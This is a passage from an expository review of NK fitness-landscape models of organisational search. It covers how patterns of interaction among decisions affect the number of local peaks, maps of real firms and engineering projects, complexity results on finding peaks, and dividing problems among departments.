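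On centralised landscapes, a firm that knows nothing of the pattern can still get stuck, and the better peak is then usually far away. Only 6.4% of the other peaks differ from the global peak in four decisions or fewer, compared with 49.9% on block-diagonal landscapes and 19% of all configurations. A configuration whose core choices differ from the global peak's can be a peak only if switching a core decision back does not improve it. Close to the global peak, switching back would lead to a high-performing configuration, so the other peaks tend to be distant.

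Ghemawat and Levinthal (2008), in *Choice Interactions and Business Strategy*, study this asymmetry in strategy, distinguishing choices that influence others, choices that depend on others, and autonomous choices that do neither. They simulate a generalised NK model to examine how fully a firm must spell out its strategy to perform well, and how well tactical adjustments can make up for an earlier strategic mistake. Rivkin and Siggelkow cite an earlier draft for their centralised and hierarchical patterns.

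In the simplest centralised problem, one core decision affects all 12 contributions and the other 11 decisions affect only their own. A firm that gets the core decision right and then adjusts the rest reaches about 0.69 on average. One that gets it wrong but adjusts the rest reaches about 0.61, and one that gets it right but leaves the rest to chance reaches only about 0.53. With 48 decisions, the first two figures become 0.68 and 0.64, so the loss from getting the core decision wrong is about half as large.

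This result depends heavily on how the NK model works. Changing a core decision redraws each contribution independently, so the good and bad effects partly cancel out, and they cancel more fully in larger problems. A real core decision may help or hurt most of the organisation at once, in which case tactical adjustment would make up for much less.

### A few contributions that depend on everything

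The dependent matrix is the centralised one with rows and columns exchanged. At K = 2, two contributions depend on all 12 decisions and a third contribution depends on three. The other nine are uninfluenced, meaning each depends only on its own decision. A manufacturer might come close to this if nearly everything it did affected its products' reliability, while its other sources of profit were independent of one another.

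The nine contributions that depend only on their own decisions form a smooth slope with one peak, as in a problem with K = 0. The other two depend on every decision, so any switch replaces both with new random numbers. Switching one of the nine decisions changes its own contribution by 0.33 on average and the sum of the other two by about 0.47, so the random part usually outweighs the slope. A firm with high values for both random contributions will be worse off after almost any switch, even if many of its other choices are poor. Rivkin and Siggelkow compare the resulting landscape to the dimpled surface of a golf ball.

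They tested this explanation by adding one such contribution to landscapes they already understood. Twelve independent decisions give one peak. When one contribution depends on all 12 decisions, the average rises to 58 peaks. That takes 11 interactions, while the random pattern needs about 60 to produce as many peaks. On a landscape that already had nine peaks, the same change raised the count only to 39, because fewer of the small irregularities it adds become peaks when the slopes are less smooth.

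Rivkin and Siggelkow then looked for a rule that a manager could apply by inspecting a matrix. They generated 450 landscapes at K = 3, fifty for each pattern in the table, and regressed the number of peaks on the numbers of the two special kinds of decision:

peaks = 27.4 − 4.0 × (uninfluential decisions) + 19.8 × (uninfluenced decisions)

The equation accounts for 89% of the variation. The paper recommends searching more widely when many independent decisions feed into a few sensitive outcomes, and spending less on exploration when a few core decisions shape many peripheral ones.

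The equation ranks patterns better than it predicts counts. For the dependent matrix at K = 3, which has eight uninfluenced decisions, it predicts 186 peaks, and the simulation gives 177. For the centralised matrix, which has eight uninfluential decisions, it predicts −5, and the simulation gives 6. Much of the 89% probably comes from the dependent pattern, because the others have few uninfluenced decisions or none. In the NK model, any change in an influencing decision completely redraws the contribution of the decision it influences. Rivkin and Siggelkow suspect that where influence is milder, counting the two extreme kinds of decision would not be enough.

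Comparing the hierarchical and diagonal patterns gives a cleaner test of how uninfluential decisions affect the number of peaks. At K = 5, both patterns fill 60 of the 66 places below the diagonal of the matrix. In the hierarchical pattern, the six gaps are all in the columns of the lowest-ranked decisions, so four decisions affect no others, and there are 64 peaks on average. In the diagonal pattern, the gaps fall at random, so usually only one decision affects no others, and the average is 114 peaks.

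### What the extra peaks cost

Rivkin and Siggelkow also compared two firms that start from the same random configuration, one that can change a single decision at a time and one that can change one or two. They measured the value of wider search as the difference in the firms' performance after 300 rounds, as a share of the global peak. At K = 2, the difference is 0.023 on centralised landscapes, 0.032 on random ones and 0.068 on dependent ones. Dependent landscapes have 38 times as many peaks as centralised ones, but the gain from wider search is only three times as large.

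Across all the patterns and values of K, the number of peaks correlates with the value of wider search at 0.83, and predicts it better than K does. One exception is at K = 2, where block-diagonal landscapes have fewer peaks than diagonal ones (14.9 against 20.1), but wider search is worth more on them (0.057 against 0.039). Small blocks suit a firm that can change two decisions at once. In a block of three decisions, such a firm can reach every configuration except one in a single move, so six times out of seven the block has only one peak for that firm.

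Among the patterns in the middle of the table, the chance of reaching the global peak is also only weakly related to the number of peaks. Block-diagonal landscapes have slightly more peaks than local ones, but more searches reach the global peak on them. Srivastava and colleagues likewise found, in most of their classes of landscape, only a weak correlation between the number of peaks and ruggedness measured with 5,000 random uphill walks.

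### Maps of real firms and products

To see what real problems look like, Rivkin and Siggelkow collected 18 published maps. Eight are design structure matrices, which engineers use to record which parts of a design or which tasks in a project affect which others. The other ten are maps of firms' activities. These are the eight engineering maps, in order of size:

| Design or project | N | K |
|---|---|---|
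| Car brake system | 13 | 3.8 |
| Kodak cartridge | 14 | 2.5 |
| Car climate control | 16 | 1.4 |
| Car door | 32 | 3.4 |
| Layout of an engine compartment | 50 | 3.5 |
| Semiconductor development | 60 | 6.5 |
| Power plant | 72 | 6.8 |
| Jet engine | 111 | 5.8 |

K rises with N here, but more slowly. A line fitted to the logarithms gives K growing roughly as the square root of N, so doubling the number of elements raises the interactions per element by about 40%. Eight maps from different industries are weak evidence for this law, but they do suggest that neither of the usual assumptions, a fixed K or a fixed K/N, describes engineering projects well. K/N falls from 0.29 for the brake system to 0.05 for the jet engine.

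Among the firms, N ranges from 18 to 48 and K only from 2.2 to 3.5, and K does not rise consistently with N. Siggelkow mapped the mutual fund company Vanguard at five dates, and between 1974 and 1997 its N rose from 18 to 48 and its K from 2.2 to 3.0. In his maps of the clothing company Liz Claiborne for 1990 and 1997, N fell from 36 to 34 while K rose from 3.2 to 3.5. Porter's maps of IKEA and Southwest Airlines have 20 and 18 activities, and K is 3.4 in both.

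Vanguard also shows how much N depends on who draws the map. Porter's 1996 map has 25 activities and a K of 3.4, while Siggelkow's map from a year later has 48 activities and a K of 3.0. The firm can hardly have doubled its number of decisions in a year, so the second map is presumably just more detailed. The narrow range of K may likewise reflect how many links people tend to draw.

If K grows as slowly as these maps suggest, the complexity catastrophe would set in gradually. Extending the fitted line to a thousand decisions, far beyond the data, gives a K of about 20. The average local peak would then be about 0.65 by the formula Altenberg reports, compared with 0.55 if every decision depended on half of the others.

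Rivkin and Siggelkow ran their simulation on two of the actual matrices, with 50 landscapes for each. The brake system had 61.2 peaks on average, compared with 53.0 for random matrices with N = 13 and K = 4. The cartridge project had 57.6, compared with 53.3 for random matrices with N = 14 and K = 3. Both real patterns were more rugged than the random ones, even though the random matrices had slightly more interactions. The benchmark for the cartridge looks too high, because random matrices with K = 3 gave 23 peaks at N = 12, and two more decisions should raise that only to about 40. The true gap is probably wider.

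Even so, the real matrices are much closer to the random pattern than to either extreme. In the brake system, the size of the front piston affects seven of the other twelve elements, while the maximum stroke of the booster affects only itself, so influence is uneven but far from fully centralised. Influence in Vanguard's map is also uneven and closely follows a power law. In the simulations, the power-law pattern gave about as many peaks as the random one.

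### The same patterns in larger problems

All ten patterns were compared at N = 12, which is smaller than any of the real maps, and the differences between patterns grow with N. Hwang and colleagues derive the factor by which the number of peaks grows with each added decision. This factor depends on the pattern, although Weinberger had argued in 1991 that the pattern makes no difference to the number of peaks. The table gives the factor when K stays at 2. The figure for the random pattern comes from Hwang and colleagues' formula for landscapes in which the interactions are spread evenly over all possible groups of decisions, and their simulations of random patterns follow it closely.

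| Pattern | Peaks at N = 12 | Factor per added decision |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 3.4 | 1.00 |
| Random | 10.7 | 1.22 |
| Separate blocks | 14.9 | 1.26 |
| Dependent | 129.0 | 1.92 |

The small gap between 1.22 and 1.26 compounds with each added decision. With 12 decisions, separate blocks have about 1.4 times as many peaks as random interactions. The ratio rises to about four with 48 decisions and about thirty with 111, the size of the jet engine.

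The factor for the dependent pattern can be derived from configurations in which both of the contributions that depend on every decision are close to their maximum of 1. Switching one decision redraws both, so it improves performance only if the gain in that decision's own contribution exceeds their combined loss, which has a probability of 1/24. An added decision therefore leaves such a configuration a peak 23 times out of 24 while doubling the number of configurations, which gives a factor of 2 × 23/24, or 1.92. The same reasoning with only one such contribution, worked through in full at N = 12, gives 59 peaks, compared with 58 in the simulation.

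At the other end, Hwang and colleagues study a star pattern, which is nearly the same as the centralised one. K central decisions affect every contribution, so there are at most 2^K peaks, and the average number approaches this limit as N grows. The best configuration for each central setting has the better of two random numbers for almost every decision. A neighbour with a different central setting has not had this selection, so it becomes less likely to beat that configuration as the number of decisions grows.

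Adding decisions therefore makes the global peak much harder to find under some patterns than under others. In the block-diagonal simulations, 28.9% of searches found the global peak at N = 12. With 48 decisions, a search would have to succeed in four times as many blocks, so its chance of finding the global peak would be about 0.7%. Under the centralised pattern, there would still be at most eight peaks, and an uphill search should find the best of them at least about one time in eight.

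### Why spreading interactions out gives fewer peaks

Hwang and colleagues find two classes among patterns in which every contribution depends on the same number of decisions and every decision affects the same number of contributions. When K is large, the share of configurations that are peaks is roughly

exp(−β × N × ln(K + 1) / (K + 1))

with β = 1 for separate blocks and for neighbours in a ring, and β = 2 for random interactions. With normally distributed contributions, they prove that β must lie between 1 and 2 for all patterns of this regular kind. The more organised patterns are the more rugged ones.

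Buzas and Dinitz help to explain this in *An analysis of NK landscapes* by rewriting a landscape as a sum of separate terms. These are the overall average, a main effect for each decision (the average difference its choice makes), and an interaction for each pair or larger group of decisions that occur together in some contribution. The number of terms is the landscape's rank. The shop chain described earlier has a rank of 7, from one average, three main effects and three pair interactions.

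If N and K are fixed and every decision affects equally many contributions, more interaction terms mean fewer peaks. With N = 50 and K at 3, 4 or 5, Buzas and Dinitz found a correlation of −1.00, to two decimal places, between rank and the expected number of peaks. In this class of patterns, the interactions together always account for the same share of the variation in performance. Each interaction is therefore weaker on average when there are more of them, and weak interactions seldom change which option is better for a decision. At K = 2, an average main effect has the same variance as a pair interaction if the decisions form separate blocks, but three times the variance if no two decisions occur together more than once.

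With 12 decisions and K = 2, the rank is 29 for separate blocks, 49 for neighbours in a ring and at most 61 for random interactions. Rivkin and Siggelkow's peak counts for these patterns fall as rank rises, as expected, from 14.9 to 14.0 to 10.7. The star pattern has a rank of 44, so it should have about as many peaks as the ring, yet the centralised landscapes have only 3.4. Rank fails to predict the number of peaks when some decisions affect more contributions than others, and the largest differences in the 2007 counts arise in such patterns. When Buzas and Dinitz let decisions differ in this way, the correlation between rank and the number of peaks turned positive and weaker, between 0.57 and 0.81. Without the one pattern of maximum rank, it was no longer statistically significant.

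They also show that the distribution of the random numbers matters. With 20 decisions and K = 4, landscapes averaged 619 peaks when the numbers were uniformly distributed, as in Rivkin and Siggelkow's simulations, but only 444 when the distribution was highly skewed, with many small contributions and a few very large ones.

### Uneven interactions

Why uneven influence sometimes raises and sometimes lowers the number of peaks becomes clearer with a measure used by Ghafari, Castro Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima*. Their measure, γ, is the correlation between the effect of a change in one configuration and the effect of the same change after one other decision has switched. It is 1 if there are no interactions, and 0 if a single switch elsewhere makes the old effect worthless as a guide. For landscapes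 in which no decisions are special and the values follow a normal distribution, they prove that the expected number of peaks depends only on N and γ:

2^N × ∫ φ(x) × Φ(x√((1 − γ)/(1 + γ)))^N dx

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. In an NK landscape γ depends only on how many marks each row of the influence matrix has. If a row has m marks, counting the one on the diagonal, then

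γ = 1 − Σ m(m − 1) / ((N − 1) Σ m)

with both sums taken over all the rows.

With 12 decisions and K = 2, γ is 0.82 for every pattern whose rows all have three marks, including the random, local, block-diagonal and centralised ones, so the formula gives about 12 peaks for each. The random pattern has 10.7, the local and block-diagonal ones have a few more, and the centralised one has 3.4. For the dependent pattern, γ is 0.32 because two rows have 12 marks each. The formula gives about 140 peaks for this pattern, not far from the simulated 129, although it was not meant for such an uneven pattern.

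The two extremes of the 2007 study have different causes. The dependent pattern has the same average K as the others, but it has more interdependence in the sense that a change in one decision disturbs the effects of other changes much more. The centralised pattern has exactly as much interdependence in this sense as the random one, and only its arrangement makes the search easier.

Ghafari and colleagues also vary the arrangement of interactions while holding γ fixed. Grouping the interactions into blocks slightly raises the number of peaks, which is consistent with the modest difference between local and random patterns in the 2007 study. Confining them to a small subset of the decisions sharply reduces the number of peaks. In the most extreme case, the number of interacting decisions is proportional to √N, and the number of peaks grows exponentially with √N instead of N.

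Moderate unevenness can raise or lower the number of peaks. If some decisions take part in no interactions, fewer decisions can produce peaks, but the interactions among the rest must be stronger to keep γ the same. The stronger interactions can outweigh the loss of decisions if the interactions are moderate and only a few decisions stand apart. Rivkin and Siggelkow's regression also gives these separate decisions, which Ghemawat and Levinthal call autonomous, two opposing effects. They influence no other decisions, which lowers the predicted number of peaks, and no other decisions influence them, which raises it.

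Ghafari and colleagues conjecture that separate blocks mark the upper end of the plausible range for realistic landscapes, and concentration in a few decisions marks the lower end. The dependent pattern stays below the upper end only if one measures interdependence by γ rather than by the average K. In their test against measured biological landscapes, the average number of peaks came close to the formula. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because those landscapes had only three to five genetic sites and the block model would have fitted almost as well.

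They also warn that a small sample of sites can mislead, since the apparent number of peaks may depend on whether the sample contains a tightly interacting cluster or mostly independent sites. Maps of firms have the same problem. Porter's map of Vanguard has 25 activities and Siggelkow's has 48, and leaving out the company's few most influential choices would make its search problem look different.

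## The computing time needed to find a peak

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how fast the work of solving it grows as the problem gets larger. Suppose one method needs N² steps for N decisions and another needs 2^N. For 10 decisions they need 100 and 1,024 steps, and for 100 decisions they need 10,000 and about 1.3 × 10^30. The first method runs in polynomial time, which means its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of N. The second runs in exponential time, which means each added decision multiplies the number of steps by a constant factor. Computer scientists treat polynomial time as feasible and exponential time as infeasible. This rule is crude, since a method that needs N^20 steps would also be impractical, but faster computers do little to change it. A computer a thousand times faster would let the 2^N method handle only about ten more decisions.

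For many problems, nobody knows whether a polynomial-time method exists. One example is whether any configuration on a given landscape performs better than 0.8. A proposed configuration can be checked quickly by looking up its N contributions and averaging them, but finding one that passes may take a long search. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" can be checked quickly in this way. The hardest questions in NP are NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time method for any one of them would provide one for every question in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

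### Which NK problems are NP-complete

Weinberger (1996), in *NP Completeness of Kauffman's N-k Model, A Tuneable Rugged Fitness Landscape*, compared two versions of the model. When each contribution depends on the K nearest decisions in a row, an efficient algorithm can calculate the global peak. When the K decisions may lie anywhere in the problem, even determining whether the global peak exceeds a given value is NP-complete. According to *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, Weinberger's proof covered K of 3 or more, and in 2000 Wright, Thompson and Zhang extended it to K = 2 and found a polynomial-time method for K = 1. If NP-complete problems are infeasible, this version therefore becomes infeasible at K = 2.

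| Decisions that affect a contribution | K | Finding the global peak |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 | linear time |
| Any | 1 | polynomial time |
| Any | 2 or more | NP-complete |
| Nearest in a row or ring | any fixed value | polynomial time |

The proofs start from satisfiability, the problem of whether a set of yes-or-no choices can meet a list of conditions. One condition might be "a broad range, or thorough training, or weekly deliveries". A contribution can represent a condition by taking the value 1 when it holds and 0 otherwise, so the best possible performance is 1 only if all the conditions can hold together. A contribution with K = 2 can represent a condition on three decisions, and satisfiability is already NP-complete with three decisions per condition.

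The number of peaks does not indicate this boundary. Ochoa and colleagues mention earlier work that found no significant difference in the average number of local peaks between random and adjacent interactions. In Rivkin and Siggelkow's counts, the adjacent pattern has slightly more peaks than the random one.

### Solving a ring of decisions

The shop chain described earlier has three decisions arranged in a ring, and training affects only two contributions, its own and that of the range. For each combination of range and deliveries, the chain can work out which level of training is better and then leave training out of the rest of the search. The table shows the sum of the two contributions for each case.

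| Range | Deliveries | Basic training | Thorough training | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Weekly | 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 | 1.3, basic |
| Narrow | Daily | 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 | 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 | 1.4, basic |
| Broad | Weekly | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 | 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 | 1.1, thorough |
| Broad | Daily | 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 1.8, thorough |

Deliveries are chosen in the same way. With a narrow range, the total is 1.3 + 0.5 = 1.8 for weekly deliveries and 1.4 + 0.1 = 1.5 for daily ones. With a broad range, it is 1.1 + 0.4 = 1.5 for weekly deliveries and 1.8 + 0.9 = 2.7 for daily ones. The broad range has the highest total, and tracing the steps back from it gives daily deliveries and thorough training. The total of 2.7 is an average of 0.90, which is the global peak. This method, dynamic programming, never compares local peaks, so it cannot get stuck on one.

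With three decisions it saves nothing. In a ring of a hundred decisions with K = 1, however, each removal takes eight sums and leaves a ring one decision shorter, so the whole calculation takes about 800 sums instead of 1.3 × 10^30 comparisons. With a larger K, the calculation has to allow for the K decisions on either side of the stretch it has already removed. That makes 2^(2K) combinations, with two options for the next decision in each, and the total is about

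N × 2^(2K+1)

| | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 100 | 800 | 3,200 | 204,800 | 210 million |
| N = 200 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 409,600 | 419 million |

Doubling the number of decisions, N, doubles the computing time, while raising K by one quadruples it. The method would therefore be of little use if K grew in proportion to N. With 100 decisions and K = 50, for example, it would take longer than trying every configuration.

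Random interactions make the method impractical even at a small K. Removing a decision links all the decisions that shared a contribution with it. In a ring, these decisions are close together, so the table stays the same size. In a random pattern, each removal adds decisions from elsewhere in the problem, until the table covers a sizeable share of all the decisions. This cannot happen at K = 1, because N decisions then have only N interactions and each connected group contains at most one loop.

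Rivkin relied on NP-completeness to rule out a rival calculating a leader's strategy. His argument is sound when the interactions have no order like that of a ring. If a hundred decisions form a ring with K = 5, a rival could do the calculation in a moment, but it would first have to know all 6,400 entries in the contribution tables. A firm that observes only its total profit knows none of them.

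Accepting a configuration below the global peak can reduce computing time, but the general guarantee is weak. The 2008 paper *Analysis of Estimation of Distribution Algorithms and Genetic Algorithms on NK Landscapes* cites a polynomial-time method whose result falls short of the best value by at most a fraction 1 − 1/2^(K+1) of that value. At K = 2, this guarantees only an eighth of the best performance. A random configuration does at least as well as this guarantee on average, because the mean of eight non-negative numbers is at least an eighth of the largest.

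### When even a local peak is out of reach

An organisation might not seek the global peak and instead improve until it can improve no further. Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, distinguish two ways this can go wrong: the searcher can stop on a poor peak, or take exponentially long to reach any peak.

*Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* proves, as its main result, that the second failure can occur at K = 2. The proof starts from a problem that computer scientists already knew to be hard. In that problem, each condition involves two decisions and has a weight, and the aim is to meet conditions with a large total weight. The proof adds one extra decision for every condition. The extra decision contributes the weight of its condition if the other two decisions meet it, plus 1 if the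 extra decision is switched on. Each contribution depends on three decisions, so K = 2. Once all the extra decisions are on, they stay on, and every uphill path among the other decisions matches an uphill path in the original problem.

Some NK landscapes with K = 2 have starting points from which every uphill path to a local peak takes at least 2^(cN) changes, where c is a positive constant. This has been proved unconditionally. Even if searchers may jump, go downhill or study the contribution tables, no polynomial-time method of any kind finds a local peak on every landscape with K = 2, unless a class of local search problems that most computer scientists consider infeasible turns out to be feasible.

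Kaznatcheev (2018), in *Computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution*, built on these results to separate easy landscapes, where a searcher can reach a local peak in a moderate number of steps, from hard ones, where that takes infeasibly long. Kaznatcheev (2020), in *Algorithmic Biology of Evolution and Ecology*, gives an example of a hard landscape with six decisions, a single peak and no pair of decisions that reverse each other's effects. A searcher that always makes the single change that gains most takes 14 changes to reach the peak, although two improving changes would be enough from the same starting point. The number of changes roughly doubles with every two decisions added. With 120 decisions it is about 2.3 × 10^18, which would take some 73 billion years at one change a second.

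### Long climbs with few interactions

Larger versions of the six-decision example need a dense web of interactions, which is a weakness in a model of organisations. Kaznatcheev and Volgering asked how sparse the interactions can be while every uphill path remains exponentially long. They measured sparseness by pathwidth, which can be found by passing the decisions through a frame. A decision that leaves the frame cannot return, and every group of decisions that interact must be in the frame together at some point. The pathwidth is one less than the number of decisions the smallest workable frame can hold, so a plain chain of decisions has a pathwidth of 1.

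Kaznatcheev and Volgering bring together what earlier work had established for uphill search, and add the last row themselves:

| Interactions | Longest climb |
|---|---|
| None | at most N changes |
| Pairs of decisions that form a tree, without loops | at most N(N + 1)/2 changes |
| Pathwidth 2 | the steepest path can be exponentially long |
| Pathwidth 3 | every path from some starting points can be exponentially long |

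With a hundred decisions, search takes at most 100 changes to reach a peak if the decisions don't interact, and at most 5,050 if their interactions form a tree. They conjecture that at pathwidth 2 there is always a short path to a peak, even if the steepest path is long.

The construction is a chain of m groups of eight decisions. In each group, six decisions generate the long climb and two act as a lock that allows only one group to move at a time. Before a group can finish its own ten changes, the groups after it must go through their whole sequence forwards and then in reverse. Adding a group therefore doubles the length of the climb and adds ten changes, so the full climb takes 10 × (2^m − 1) changes. Only one change improves performance at each point, so a searcher who accepts only improvements has no choice of route.

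| Decisions | Changes on the only uphill path | Sums by dynamic programming, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 128 |
| 16 | 30 | 256 |
| 96 | 40,950 | 1,536 |
| 160 | 10,485,750 | 2,560 |

The last column is based on each removal needing at most 16 sums with a frame of four decisions. Someone who knows the interactions and can calculate can therefore solve the problem easily, while someone who can only make one improvement after another cannot feasibly solve it at larger sizes. But the construction requires the weights of the interactions to grow exponentially along the chain. In a chain of twenty groups, some interactions matter hundreds of thousands of times as much as others, and few organisations can have decisions like that.

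### A limit that depends on a few core decisions

Low pathwidth does not protect an uphill searcher, so Kaznatcheev (2026), in *Vertex cover number of valued constraints is a structural parameter*, turns to a stricter measure, k. It is the smallest number of decisions that an organisation would have to fix so that no interactions remained among the others. If a problem has n decisions, steepest uphill search reaches a local peak in at most

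2^(2k) × (n − k + 1)

changes. The searcher does not need to know which decisions form the core.

The proof limits the number of changes outside the core, then the number of core changes between them. For any one setting of the core, each of the other n − k decisions has an option that is better however the rest are set. Because the searcher always takes the largest gain, it makes at most n − k changes outside the core under that setting, even if it leaves the setting and returns. The core has 2^k settings, so there are at most 2^k × (n − k) changes outside it. Between two consecutive changes outside the core, performance keeps rising, so no core setting can recur and there are at most 2^k − 1 core changes. Multiplying the two limits gives the bound.

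Kaznatcheev also bounds the expected length when the searcher picks improvements at random, at 2^k × n(n − k).

| n | k | Steepest uphill search, at most | Random improvements, expected at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 6,272 | 77,600 |
| 200 | 3 | 12,672 | 315,200 |
| 100 | 6 | 389,120 | 601,600 |

For steepest search, doubling the number of decisions roughly doubles the limit, while adding three core decisions multiplies it by 62. The limit grows linearly with the number of decisions and exponentially with the size of the core. A better proof could not remove the exponential growth, because Kaznatcheev constructs problems where every uphill path from one starting point has at least 9/128 × 2^k × (n − k) changes. In these problems, the core has to pass through a long sequence of settings, and at every second step all the other decisions must switch before the core can change again.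 With 100 decisions and a core of 20, every such path has at least 5.9 million changes.

The bound differs sharply between the two extreme patterns in Rivkin and Siggelkow's study, which both have 12 decisions and 24 interactions. In the centralised pattern, fixing the three core decisions leaves the other nine independent, so k is 3 (or 2, if the third core decision affects only the other two). With k = 3, the limit is 64 × 10 = 640 changes. If the problem grew to 200 decisions around the same core, the limit would be the 12,672 in the table. In the dependent pattern, two contributions depend on all 12 decisions, so any two decisions left free still interact. That makes k = 11, the largest value possible with 12 decisions. The formula then gives about 8.4 million changes, which is too high to be informative because there are only 4,096 configurations and an uphill path never visits the same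 one twice.

The structure in the theorem is not the only one that keeps searches short, so a high k does not mean that a search will be long. Dependent landscapes have a high k, but they have 129 peaks on average, and an uphill searcher usually gets stuck early. Decomposable problems also have a high k. If 99 decisions fall into separate blocks of three, an organisation would have to fix two decisions in every block, so k is 66. But each block has only eight configurations, so an uphill path can make at most seven changes in it, and the whole search ends within 231 changes.

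### Worst cases and ordinary problems

All these theorems are about the worst problem of a given kind. NP-completeness at K = 2 means that no known polynomial-time method solves every such problem, though most of them could still be easy. It also concerns how computing time grows as N increases. At N = 12, the size of Rivkin and Siggelkow's simulations, a computer can check all 4,096 configurations. For larger landscapes, *Analysis of Estimation of Distribution Algorithms and Genetic Algorithms on NK Landscapes* used branch and bound, which is certain to find the global peak but takes exponential time, severely limiting the size of the problems it can handle.

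Gao and Culberson (2011), in *An Analysis of Phase Transition in NK Landscapes*, studied how hard randomly generated problems are. In their version each entry in a contribution table is 0 or 1, the K other decisions are picked at random, and the question is whether every contribution can be 1 at once. For K of 2 or more this is NP-complete in the worst case. With random tables, however, a polynomial-time method gives the answer with a probability approaching 1 as N grows. If each entry is 0 with a fixed probability, then as N grows it becomes almost certain that some table contains only zeros, which makes the answer no. At K = 2 and a probability of one half, a thousand decisions are enough to make this 98% likely. If zeros become rare quickly enough as N grows, the problem splits into small separate pieces, and a computer can try every combination in each.

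Gao and Culberson then required every table to have the same number of zeros, which rules out all-zero tables. At K = 2, with more than three zeros among the eight entries, large problems almost always contain two contributions that conflict directly, and a computer can find such a pair in linear time. Their experiments suggest that problems with fewer zeros are typically easy as well. All this is good evidence that a typical yes-or-no question is easier than NP-completeness implies. But an organisation that learns it cannot have everything still has to find the best compromise.

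Results for that harder task are less encouraging when interactions are dense. Chen and Tang (2025), in *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model*, use methods from the physics of disordered magnets to analyse random landscapes where K is a fixed share of N. They prove that the number of nearly best configurations that differ from one another in about half of their decisions grows exponentially with N. Close enough to the maximum, no step-by-step path connects distant configurations while keeping performance that high. This holds for any fixed share, however small. At lower levels of performance, they show that such a path very likely exists if K/N is small enough. Their result describes typical landscapes, so it is more relevant to organisations than a worst-case result. But the engineering maps that Rivkin and Siggelkow collected suggest that K/N falls as projects get larger, and the theorem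 does not cover that case.

Extremely long climbs seem unlikely in practice. On ordinary NK landscapes with 96 decisions and K = 2, Kauffman and Weinberger's searchers stopped after 45 changes on average. Also, if performance lies between 0 and 1, a path of ten million changes improves it by less than one ten-millionth per change on average, and no manager could tell most of those gains from chance.

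Performance cannot exceed 1, so a search that starts at 0.5 can make at most 69 successive improvements of 1% or more. Even on the hardest landscape, steepest search therefore needs at most 69 changes to reach a configuration where no single change gains as much as 1%. This guarantee means little with a thousand decisions, because at K = 2 a typical change affects only about three contributions in a thousand and could not gain 1% in the first place. A threshold of 0.01% would be more sensible, and it raises the limit to about 6,900 changes. Kaznatcheev proves more generally that steepest search gets near a peak in polynomial time if "near" means that the remaining gains are below a moderately small percentage, but that on hard landscapes no feasible search can make those gains arbitrarily small.

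Kaznatcheev treats how common hard landscapes are as an empirical question. The evidence so far comes from biology. In one laboratory experiment, bacteria in an unchanging environment were still improving after 50,000 generations, and their gains shrank slowly. Gains must shrink slowly on a hard landscape, but they can on an easy one too, so this is only suggestive. In yeast, none of the 981 single mutations tested in one gene improved on the natural version, but two of 207 mutations in another gene were clearly better. The first gene seems to have reached its peak, and the second has not.

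A problem that is easy for a computer can still take an organisation too long to solve. A computer makes 6,272 changes in an instant, but a firm that changed one decision a week would need 120 years to make them. To follow the steepest path, the firm would also have to try all 100 possible changes before making each one.

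## Splitting one problem among several departments

An organisation can shorten a search by dividing its decisions among departments that work at the same time. How well this works depends on how the decisions interact, a point that goes back to Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004), in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, quote Simon's definition of a complex system as one with many parts "that interact in a nonsimple way". Simon thought fully decomposable systems were rare in nature but nearly decomposable ones were not. In a nearly decomposable system, the interactions between groups of parts are much weaker than those within them. In an NK landscape, where interactions are about equally strong on average, few links between groups have much the same effect as weak ones.

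The finest possible division gives every decision to a different person. Marengo, Dosi and colleagues point out in *The Structure of Problem-Solving Knowledge and the Structure of Organisations* (2000) that if each of N decisions has n options, this takes at most n × N trials, while searching the whole problem takes n^N. With 12 decisions and five options each, that is 60 trials compared with 244 million. But aircraft designers who choose each part separately might reject a more powerful engine, because it can make the aircraft worse until they also change the wings.

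### The largest group that has to change together

In *Interdependencies, nearly decomposability and adaptation*, Frenken, Marengo and Valente build on Scott Page's *Two Measures of Difficulty* (1996) and measure difficulty by how finely an organisation can divide a problem and still be sure of finding the global peak. A group of decisions passes their test if setting it to its values at the global peak, with all other decisions unchanged, never lowers performance from any starting configuration. One department can then settle that group without consulting the others. A cover is a set of passing groups that together include every decision. The cover size is the number of decisions in a cover's largest group, for the cover where that number is lowest. It is 1 when there are no interactions and at most N, the total number of decisions, because the group of all decisions always passes.

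To compute it, one tests single decisions, then pairs, then groups of three, and stops when the passing groups together include every decision. The global peak for the shop chain described earlier is 111 (broad range, thorough training, daily deliveries). Tests starting from 000, where performance is 0.60, are enough to rule out every group that fails.

| Group set to its values at the global peak | Move from 000 | Performance | Passes? |
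|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 100 | 0.40 | no |
| Training | 010 | 0.30 | no |
| Deliveries | 001 | 0.50 | no |
| Range and training | 110 | 0.50 | no |
| Training and deliveries | 011 | 0.40 | no |
| Range and deliveries | 101 | 0.60 | yes, by a tie |
| All three | 111 | 0.90 | yes |

Training passes only as part of the whole, so the cover size is 3. Frenken and colleagues also define the ascent size, which is the number of decisions that have to change at once if the organisation settles the groups in a suitable order. Once the chain has a broad range and daily deliveries, thorough training is the better choice by itself, so the ascent size is 2. (A chain at 000 would have to accept a move to 101 that brings no gain.)

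Marengo and Dosi, in *Division of Labor, Organizational Coordination and Market Mechanisms in Collective Problem-Solving*, use a looser test. They require only that departments can reach the global peak from any start if they take turns and keep changes that do not lower overall performance. In their three-decision example, the configurations rank 100, 010, 110, 011, 001, 000, 111, 101 from best to worst. No group of fewer than all three decisions passes the strict test. Yet if one department handles the first two decisions and another handles the third, they always reach 100. From 111, the larger department moves to 011, the smaller one then moves to 010, and the larger one can now move to 100.

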